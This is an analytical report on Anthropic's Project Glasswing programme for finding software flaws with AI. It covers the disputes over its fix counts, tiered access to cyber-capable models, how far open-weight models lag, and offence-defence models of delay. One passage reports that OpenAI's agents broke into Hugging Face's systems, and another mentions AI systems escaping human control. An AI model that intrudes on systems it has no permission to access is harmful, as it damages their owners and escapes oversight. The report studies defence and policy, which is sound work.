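Maintainers are slowly catching up with the reports, but the model is finding candidate flaws faster than people are reporting them. Between the two dates, the number of candidates grew by about 15,000 and the number of reports by about 3,500. Many candidates will turn out to be false, trivial or repeats, so the backlog of real flaws is smaller than the gap between candidates and reports.

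### What the partners found

The dashboard leaves out the flaws that partners find in their own software, which are probably most of what the programme has achieved and are harder to check. In May Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in about a month. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Palo Alto Networks issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

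On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new member's software could be catastrophic, and for most of the new members it could affect more than 100 million people.

In October, Anthropic claimed that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, CNA reported. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were rated high or critical. The partners' total is plausible because there were about 200 partners by then, and about 65 could account for it if each found as many flaws as Cloudflare did in the first month.

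The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, because partners that found many flaws may have been the most likely to respond. The partners presumably verified the flaws themselves, and there is no public list for outsiders to check. CNA's report also gives no figure for how many the partners fixed. Mozilla's 271 flaws are the clearest case, because Mozilla says it fixed them all and browsers mostly update automatically.

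### The dispute over the number of fixes

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic keeps a ledger with an entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows little more than a hash, a short code computed from the finding's full text. Any change to the text would produce a different hash, so once Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders can check that they haven't been rewritten since the hash was posted. Outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

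Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has followed the ledger since it opened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 entries marked as fixed on 2 November, compares them with the 37,966 candidates and calls the outcome a "staggering failure". The comparison is unfair, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The 217 fixes are 4 percent of the 5,087 reports, and the 629 patches on the dashboard are 12 percent.

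The two figures should be much closer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed the same gap in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. Over the next two months, the ledger added 15 fixes and the dashboard 208. Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details, which could explain some of the lag, but most of the 421 should have passed that point by November. It looks as if Anthropic has not kept the ledger up to date. Garrity's complaint about the record-keeping was right, but fixes had probably not stalled as he claimed.

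His own research supports this. He found 442 CVE records (entries in the public catalogue) that he could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of those published in 2026 and twice the 217 fixes in the ledger. Entries usually appear once there is a fix, so the actual number of fixes is probably well above the ledger's count.

The ledger's duplicates rose from 2 in September to about 1,650 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, and the company says it stopped counting many flaws it had already reported after discovering that they were repeats. The duplicates are therefore poor evidence for Garrity's further claim that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them, though they do mean that Anthropic told some maintainers about the same flaw more than once. Garrity has better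 evidence: maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

His claim about severity is better supported. Among flaws in the September ledger that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 percent high or critical, compared with only 51.3 percent for the maintainers.

He found evidence of attacks on only 2 of the 442 flaws, one of them in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and he doubts that the rest are much use to attackers. He may be right, but a successful programme would also result in few attacks, because its purpose is to get flaws fixed before anyone attacks them. His count excludes flaws that Anthropic has not yet disclosed.

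The figures in the dispute measure different things:

| Figure | What it includes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| 37,966 candidates | Every crash or suspected flaw that Anthropic's models produced in open-source code | Any check that the flaw is real |
| 94.2% real | Findings that outside firms reviewed, including repeats and flaws that maintainers will not fix | The 3,225 reports sent without an outside check |
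| 629 patched | Reported flaws for which maintainers later released a fix | Installation, and partners' fixes to their own software |
| 217 fixed | Ledger entries marked as fixed | Fixes missing from the ledger, and partners' fixes to their own software |
| 442 CVE records | Published flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to Anthropic | Fixes without a CVE record |
| 129,000 verified | Flaws that surveyed partners found between April and July | Other partners, later months and the number fixed |

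### Bulk reports and the curl review

Anthropic's reviewers could not check the model's findings as fast as it produced them. On 8 October the company said it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). It had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. It also launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan of their project and check the findings themselves.

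Bulk reporting shortens Anthropic's queue of flaws but leaves maintainers to sort the reports. By 2 November, the dashboard's count of reports sent directly to maintainers had fallen to 3,225, after Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If this count and the earlier one cover the same reports, maintainers spent time on roughly 1,700 reports that Anthropic later removed, about a third of the total.

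In May, Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a data-transfer tool. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* quotes the conclusion of curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

curl was a hard test, because people have tested and audited it more than almost any other program of its kind. But there were more flaws to find. After the Mythos report a community effort turned up many more, and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that one release fixed 18, all of low or medium severity. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes how the AI-written reports he received had changed from "slop" to "high quality chaos" since about March. Other people were evidently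 finding real flaws with other tools. wolfSSL, which also tests its code heavily, had the opposite experience with Mythos Preview, so neither project is a safe guide to the rest.

In the autumn, curl received 45 reports from OSS Scanner. VulnCheck counts 34 that are now public. Curl's developers decided that 19 of these were not vulnerabilities and 6 were minor ones, and they have yet to assess the other 9. VulnCheck argues that this casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of findings are real. But that rate covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed, and the scanner's reports don't go through that review.

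The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a flaw. Stenberg found that 41 of the 45 reports described a real problem in the code. No user had ever run into most of these problems, and an attacker could do little with them. He was glad to fix them but found their severity "trivial", and wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if this continued. A maintainer has to read a report to learn that the problem is harmless, so a scanner that produces mostly accurate reports can still waste much of a small team's time.

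### Help with fixing and installing

Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, launched a programme called Lightwell in June to work on the later stages. Many companies run old versions of open-source components because a newer version might break their systems, but maintainers tend to fix only recent versions. Red Hat therefore writes backports, which are fixes adapted to the old version a customer is using. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a customer reports a flaw in a particular version, and Red Hat judges how serious it is, writes the fix and agrees it with the project's developers. It then builds and signs the corrected software, which the customer only has to install.

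IBM and Red Hat announced $5 billion and 20,000 engineers for Lightwell, with large banks and card companies among the first customers. By the time the main service became generally available a few months later, Lightwell had fixed over 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries. Because Red Hat coordinates its fixes with the libraries' developers, some should reach everyone who uses the current versions. Backports to older versions go to Red Hat's enterprise customers, so a small clinic running the same old software would not get them.

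Anthropic's help has come mostly as credits. In August it announced a $35 million fund for organisations that patch open-source software, all in credits for its models, on top of the $100 million from April. Credits can pay for a model to check findings and draft patches, but they can't pay volunteers to review them. Anthropic has also given $4 million in direct donations and supports joint efforts to fix flaws, such as Akrites, which the Linux Foundation runs.

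### Wider access in three tiers

Anthropic also looked for ways to give more defenders the model's results without giving them direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the main danger comes from people who can instruct the model directly. From 21 August, Claude Security customers could have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their code, but they received only a list of flaws and suggested fixes and couldn't ask the model to write an attack. A list of flaws in somebody else's program would still be useful to an attacker, so the safety of the arrangement depends on how well Anthropic checks whose code a customer is scanning.

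On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme that relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security staff. The new Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws, including individuals | Work such as malware analysis and responding to attacks |
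| Red Team | Organisations only | Testing a system by attacking it with the owner's permission |
| Specialized | A small group of organisations, each reviewed jointly with the US government | Testing of power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks, with the fewest restrictions |

Existing Glasswing members move into the top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company aims to answer applications within seven business days. Anthropic keeps records of members' use to look for misuse. It may refuse organisations whose identity it can't confirm or whose governments might force them to share access, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police.

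### Whom Anthropic chose

A private company chose who could use the strongest available tool for defense, and it started with some of the world's richest companies. The flyingpenguin blog post *Cartel or Not?* argues that a firm that truly believed it had found an unprecedented means of attack would have worked quietly with the owners of the affected systems and published after the repairs.

Anthropic did more or less that for individual flaws, as with wolfSSL. On 7 April, before most of the flaws had been patched, it announced what a model could now do, which informed attackers but also warned thousands of defenders who were not partners. Working quietly with several hundred projects for months would have been hard in any case, since a single developer's public patch can reveal a secret, as happened with Meltdown.

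Starting with the largest software makers was a reasonable way to protect many people quickly, because one fix in Windows or Firefox reaches hundreds of millions of machines. But three of the launch partners (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks) sell security products, and their smaller competitors had to wait. Small open-source projects had to wait too, as Commey's argument about restrictions implies. From April to October, their maintainers mostly received reports from the model rather than access to it.

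The tiers partly address this complaint, because a lone maintainer can now apply. But individuals still can't get the Red Team tier, and a power grid operator outside the United States needs approval from both a foreign government and a foreign company to get the top tier.

### Interests on both sides

Anthropic sells the model, and describing it as too dangerous to release is good advertising. Anthropic also chose and engaged the firms that confirm its findings. VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, and its customers need that data more if AI tools report thousands of flaws that hardly matter. Its June article on the ledger ends with an invitation to try its products.

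Each side's interest in the dispute does not show that its figures are wrong. Both took their numbers from the same public records, so readers can check where each overstated its case. The partners' results have no public record, so the largest claim in the dispute has the least evidence behind it.

### How much of the head start defenders used

In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally strong models within 6 to 12 months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027. Partners with their own engineers used the time well. Mozilla fixed its flaws within one release, and Anthropic says Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

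Open-source projects had much less chance to prepare. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity calculated in June that Anthropic would need 2.4 years to report all its candidates at the pace of the first 60 days. Not all of them matter, but Anthropic expected 3,900 serious flaws among the candidates it had in May and had reported 530. At the same pace, it would have needed until about June 2027, the latest date in its own forecast, to report the rest. Maintainers would still have had to write patches, and owners to install them.

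Some of the lead time passed before maintainers knew about the flaws. As of 2 November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers. The rest include duplicates and flaws that maintainers would not bother to fix, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it lacks the capacity to report. While those flaws go unreported, users of the software are no safer than if the model had never found them.

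In 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. For now, it is giving maintainers another 30 days to fix serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

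## Proposals for using the interval before AI capabilities spread

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, acting on an idea that policy researchers had already described in general terms. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that defenders should use the adaptation buffer, the time before a new capability spreads, to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do.

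Toner was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing the parameters of the strongest models and building in safeguards. She accepts that AI could make far worse attacks possible, but expects the plan to fail if it aims to keep terrorists from getting it indefinitely. Training the best model costs more every year, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls fast. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. The computing for it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

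A government can monitor the most advanced developers by watching a few enormous computing centres, but to stop a fixed ability from spreading, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Because soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, and controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

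This is a good argument against trying to stop the spread permanently, but not against delaying it. Toner supports "limited, targeted" efforts to postpone wide availability. She also suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her position. Her argument concerns people who misuse AI, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

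### Measures outside the model

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability while taking its existence and spread as given. They divide the path to harm into five steps. The table illustrates these steps with the example of a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient).

| Step | What happens | What could reduce the harm |
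|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes convincing personal messages | Train the model to resist misuse |
| Diffusion | Criminals get access to it | Release it in stages, or only through an interface the company controls |
| Use | A criminal writes to the staff of an arms manufacturer | Hide staff names and contact details, and punish offenders |
| Initial harm | An employee lets the criminal into secret files | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, require a colleague's approval to open the files |
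| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | Plant false documents among the real ones |

The paper counts only measures at the last three steps as adaptation, and calls them avoidance, defence and remedy. It offers them as prompts for planners and does not claim that these particular measures are worthwhile. It also gives no preparation times, which vary widely. A firm can take contact details off its website in a day, but changing who may open secret files could take months. Some measures would also become less effective sooner than others. Training people to spot suspicious emails helps less as models write more convincing ones, but requiring a colleague's approval remains useful.

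The paper's remedies for attacks on critical infrastructure include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. Both also help after a storm, so an operator can justify the cost without knowing what the next AI model will do.

Planners would identify the risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they worked, repeating these steps as AI changes. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a newsletter article by one of the paper's researchers, compares this with road safety. Seat belts, speed limits and campaigns helped deaths begin to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept rising. The comparison is less encouraging about how quickly societies adapt, since by then people had been dying on the roads for most of the century.

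### How long the interval is

Researchers usually measure the interval as the lag between the strongest closed models, which only their developers can run, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists several estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newest estimate for hacking skills. Other estimates come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and from CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models.

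| Date of estimate | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking skills of GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
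| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the variation in these estimates comes from differences in the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 8 months behind on CAISI's tests of five subjects, and 5 months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models were catching up on its tests. The October figure may mean that they have fallen further behind again, or only that Epoch AI uses different tests.

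AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some easy enough for a data analyst and others meant for people with ten years of security experience. It also ran the models through a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on the simulated attack. AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. A run cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek.

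*How far behind are open models?* points out that such figures can mislead in two ways. The first model to reach a given score often does so partly by luck, and testers usually run more closed models, so the lag can look longer than it is. The figures also give only the age of the closed models that open ones now match, and nobody can yet measure how long today's closed models will stay ahead.

The unusually large jump to Mythos Preview shows why that matters. OpenAI released a rival, GPT-5.5, on 23 April 2026, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, and AISI counts both among the largest advances in hacking ability it has seen. GPT-5.5 was probably not quite as capable. The site jc-aiwiki, summarising an Epoch AI article from June, puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits and well ahead of GPT-5.5. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5, from the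 same family.

Open-weight models were further behind. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back its parameters to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Six or seven months earlier was January or February, shortly before Mythos Preview. If open developers stay 4 to 7 months behind the trend, and Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of it, they would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. That falls in the second half of Anthropic's forecast. However, this estimate relies on a second-hand figure for one skill, and open developers may also make jumps.

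Open models may already be closer to restricted ones on some tasks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports a test by the company Vals in which an open DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the tasks and OpenAI's restricted hacking model completed 81 percent. The models followed multi-step instructions in mock company networks, which is probably easier than finding unknown flaws, so the gap may be larger on other tasks.

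The lag also depends on how developers of open models train them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firm Graphistry suggested Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. Z.ai did not respond. If Graphistry is right, restricting access to a model delays developers who would imitate it as well as people who would misuse it.

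None of these lags applies to governments with their own AI programmes. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says most assessments in mid-2026 expected China either to have capabilities like those of Mythos Preview already or to develop them in slightly less than a year.

### What defenders can finish in four to seven months

Even if the interval is only four months, an organization that takes 43 days to fully patch a flaw, the median Verizon reports, would finish with more than two months to spare. But at its early pace, Anthropic would have needed about 14 months just to report the serious open-source flaws it expected to find. That is 7 to 10 months longer than the interval, and it doesn't include the time to write and install fixes. Work that depends on new staff would take even longer, since training skilled security people can take years.

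The 43 days are also becoming less safe. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public in Firefox's code but had not yet reached users. Firefox mostly updates itself, so its users are among the best placed to get a fix quickly. For this ability the adaptation buffer is over, and users now depend on Mozilla to ship each fix quickly.

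Meanwhile, a new interval has begun. In December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had hardened the network and had not built in a route for attackers. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

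The test was easier in some ways than attacking a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, nobody was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's NCSC cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Four to seven months after December would be April to July 2027, or sooner if counted from the models' release.

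### Turning access into protection

Most of the early effort to use the interval has gone into managed access. Anthropic first gave access to a small group of large organisations, while OpenAI offers a wider set of vetted defenders graduated access to its security models. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that neither company has a plan for turning access into protection where it is most needed. Ee and Kraprayoon are sympathetic critics, having proposed something much like Project Glasswing in May 2025.

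Their warning comes from China's experience with COVID-19. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the mRNA ones and many elderly people did not take them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. To avoid a similar outcome, they want a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines. It would have three jobs:

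- **Choosing whom to help first.** They would start with energy, water, transport and communications, and with software that many of these depend on. Recovery time matters too, since a grid with good fail-safes might be back in hours while a damaged water plant could take days.
- **Turning models into usable tools.** The US health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and fix flaws in hospital systems. One team is building a simulated hospital so that engineers can test fixes without touching real equipment.
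- **Getting the tools installed.** Engineers would work inside hospitals, ports and utilities that cannot afford to hire them.

The plan addresses the problem that left the NHS open to WannaCry. But governments would have to set up the programme, and simulated hospitals take time to build, so most of it would probably help against later AI capabilities rather than those of Mythos Preview. The part involving cloud companies and firms that run other organisations' security could move faster, because they already reach thousands of customers and could add AI to their existing services.

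CSIS wants Congress to fund similar help for small businesses, local utilities and open-source projects, including free access to some of the tools. It also supports the 30-day government review of new frontier models before release, set out in an executive order of 2 June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says the White House's voluntary framework reportedly leaves out open models. A 30-day review of a closed model therefore helps defenders mainly if the reviewers warn them which capabilities to expect.

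### Slowing the frontier

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies discussed lengthening the interval more directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, agreement among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI, and agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. By the end of the month President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

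Embedded evaluators could give earlier and more trustworthy notice of dangerous abilities, which is Toner's other way to lengthen the buffer, but they would not slow anything by themselves.

An agreed slowdown among only the leading companies would not delay the spread of abilities they have already demonstrated. If followers kept their pace, it would also shorten the interval between demonstration and wide availability for future abilities. Wide availability would come later, giving defenders more time, only if the followers slowed too, either because they had joined the agreement or because they depend on copying the leaders.

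### Biological risk

Toner thought the buffer had already begun for one biological danger, AI that helps novices make known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's early 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

The best direct test so far did not find that AI models helped novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some had AI models and the internet, and the others had the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others.

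Those percentages represent four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few, the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. The volunteers also used models from mid-2025. Since then, closed models have gone from failing AISI's tests on simulated networks to breaking into a hardened one, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Progress in hacking does not prove progress in biology, where a novice also needs practical skill. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the warnings of early 2025 were premature for novices doing laboratory work, but it is weak evidence about current models.

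How long biological abilities take to spread is also unknown, and AISI says its hacking figures do not carry over to other subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, so safeguards that work in closed models may already matter less.

Screening DNA orders would help regardless of which AI model someone used. Companies that make DNA from sequences customers send them can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. This is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, because it withholds a material the attacker needs. Removing virology from a model would hinder students as well as attackers, but screening leaves students free to ask an AI about viruses.

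Screening is vulnerable if any company doesn't do it, since an attacker needs only one such company. Toner took the example from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. She also lists stocks of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and faster vaccine production, though she stresses that she is not an expert in biosecurity. Screening and stocks of masks can be put in place before an outbreak, unlike a vaccine for a new pathogen.

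### Objections

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, because a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or several dangers could arrive at once. The measured lags of four to seven months support her worry, since that is long enough to install known fixes but too short to rebuild a utility's computer systems. The time is still useful to defenders. A hospital that installs its updates and separates its oldest machines from the network is safer even if the larger work is unfinished.

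Some critics worry more about who controls access. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support managed access, accept that it divides those with access from those without and makes it harder for outsiders to check companies' claims about their models. Bernardi and colleagues count spreading decision-making power among the benefits of open release. A restriction of a few months does limited damage of this kind, but renewing it with each new model does more, because the same few firms would always be ahead. Publishing admission criteria and setting a date for wider release would reduce the problem while keeping the delay.

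Open models also help defenders. AISI notes that organisations can run them without sending data to a supplier, and pay only for the computing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, telling The Next Web that a ransomware gang changes tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both can be right, since Hugging Face employs AI engineers and most hospitals do not. AISI's objection to open models is harder to answer, because nobody can withdraw a model after its open release, so a developer who misjudges the danger cannot correct the mistake.

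Finally, the people who need to prepare may ignore the warning, as many NHS trusts did before WannaCry. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The organisations least likely to act on advice often have the fewest staff to carry it out, so another alert will do little for them. Existing suppliers and automatic updates can help them without anyone there having to read an alert.

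## When delay helps defenders more than attackers

Every proposal to slow the spread of a capability assumes that the extra time will help defenders more than attackers. This is true only if defence improves by more than offence during the delay. Suppose that defenders fix half the exposed computers while attackers become able to do 50% more damage to each remaining one. The expected damage falls by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). If attackers instead become able to do three times as much damage to each, the expected damage rises by half, and defenders would have been better off facing the attack earlier.

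The same delay can help defenders more than attackers for one kind of attack but not for another. In the eleven months after the Munich agreement, Britain gained more than Germany in the air, but Germany gained more on land.

### A model of installing a fix

Suppose a fix is available on day 0 and the attack comes on day *t*. If every unpatched owner has the same chance of installing the fix on any given day, and owners take 60 days on average, the share still exposed on day *t* is e<sup>−*t*/60</sup>. Half the owners have then installed the fix after 42 days, which is close to the 43-day median that Verizon reports for fully patching a flaw.

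Some owners never install the fix. If they are a tenth of the total, the exposed share is 0.1 + 0.9e<sup>−*t*/60</sup>, which can't fall below 10 percent. The assumption is realistic, since about 9 percent of the flaw instances that Qualys counted in 2025 had no near-term prospect of a fix.

Attackers also improve. Suppose the damage they can do to each exposed computer doubles every 120 days. The last column of the table multiplies that damage by the share of computers that are exposed, with the result on day 0 set to 100.

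| Day of the attack | Exposed if everyone installs | Exposed if a tenth never do | Damage if a tenth never do and attackers improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 30 | 61% | 65% | 77 |
| 60 | 37% | 43% | 61 |
| 90 | 22% | 30% | 51 |
| 120 | 14% | 22% | 44 |
| 180 | 5% | 14% | 41 |
| 240 | 2% | 12% | 47 |
| 365 | 0.2% | 10% | 84 |

Damage is lowest if the attack comes on about day 170. After that, attackers improve faster than the remaining owners install the fix, and an attack on day 397 does as much damage as one with no delay. The first 60 days of delay remove 39 points of damage, while the last 50 before day 170 remove only 3. If the delay also does harm, such as by keeping a useful tool from defenders, it should end well before day 170.

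Delay stops helping because some owners never install the fix. If everyone installed it, the exposed share would keep falling by 1.7 percent a day while attackers improved by 0.6 percent a day, and damage would fall to about 2 by day 365. Cutting the share who never install from 10 percent to 5 lowers the minimum damage from 41 to 26, which no length of delay could do. Anyone who wins defenders a few months should therefore use part of that time to reach the owners who would otherwise do nothing.

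The result also depends on how fast attackers improve. If their damage per computer doubles in less than about 46 days, even the first day of delay makes things worse.

The model fits a single large attack, such as a worm. It understates the benefit of delay against attackers who would strike every day from the moment they could, because delay prevents all the attacks they would have made in the meantime, whatever they do later. The model also assumes that owners can get the fix from day 0. During an embargo most can't, so the curve does not start to fall until the embargo ends.

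### Why more effort can favour attack first and defence later

The offence-defence balance describes how far the technology of the day favours attacking over defending. The idea goes back to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who in 1978 separated the question of how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar spent on attack from the question of how much it gains by striking first. He argued that when attack is easier, even states that want only to be safe threaten one another, because striking is the surest way to be safe. Critics replied that the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann answered by defining it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

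Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that this ratio often changes when both sides spend more, though people often talk as if it stays the same. If $3 million of attacking forces is just enough to beat $1 million of defending forces, $6 million may be too little or more than enough to beat $2 million. This matters for delay because a delay usually lets both sides do more.

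Their simplest example is the search for software flaws. A program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. Any flaw the attacker finds and the defender misses becomes a zero-day. Neither side can find more than *N* flaws, and the expected number of zero-days is *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*. The table gives the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

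| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first the two sides find mostly different flaws, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found half of the flaws, further effort by both sides helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their paper is about investment, not time, but if a delay lets both sides search longer, a short delay can hurt the defender where a long one would help. With ten flaws, of which each side has found two, the defender is worse off if both sides stop at five, and better off only if both go past eight. In the patching model, by contrast, the first weeks of delay help the defender most.

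Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions. Suppose an attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front and needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. Each side can usefully fit only one unit of force at a point. If each side has two units, the defender, not knowing where the attack will come, puts 0.2 units at each point. The attacker puts one unit at each of two points and breaks through at both. If each side has five units, the defender has half a unit at every point, and the attacker can't fit more than twice that at any of them. They suggest that France's Maginot Line, which did not cover the Belgian border, fell short of this level of defence. If both sides had spent twice as much, the war might have gone notably better for the defence.

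Defence wins in the end when four things are true:

- Full coverage of a single point of attack stops an attack there.
- Defenders can afford full coverage everywhere.
- At lower levels of spending, attackers can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably can't achieve full coverage. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, 9 percent of the missiles get through. Ten incoming missiles produce about one hit on the ship, and a hundred produce nine, even though the defender has also fired ten times as many interceptors. A defender can't fill the sky with interceptors because they would get in each other's way, so more spending by both sides keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might achieve full coverage.

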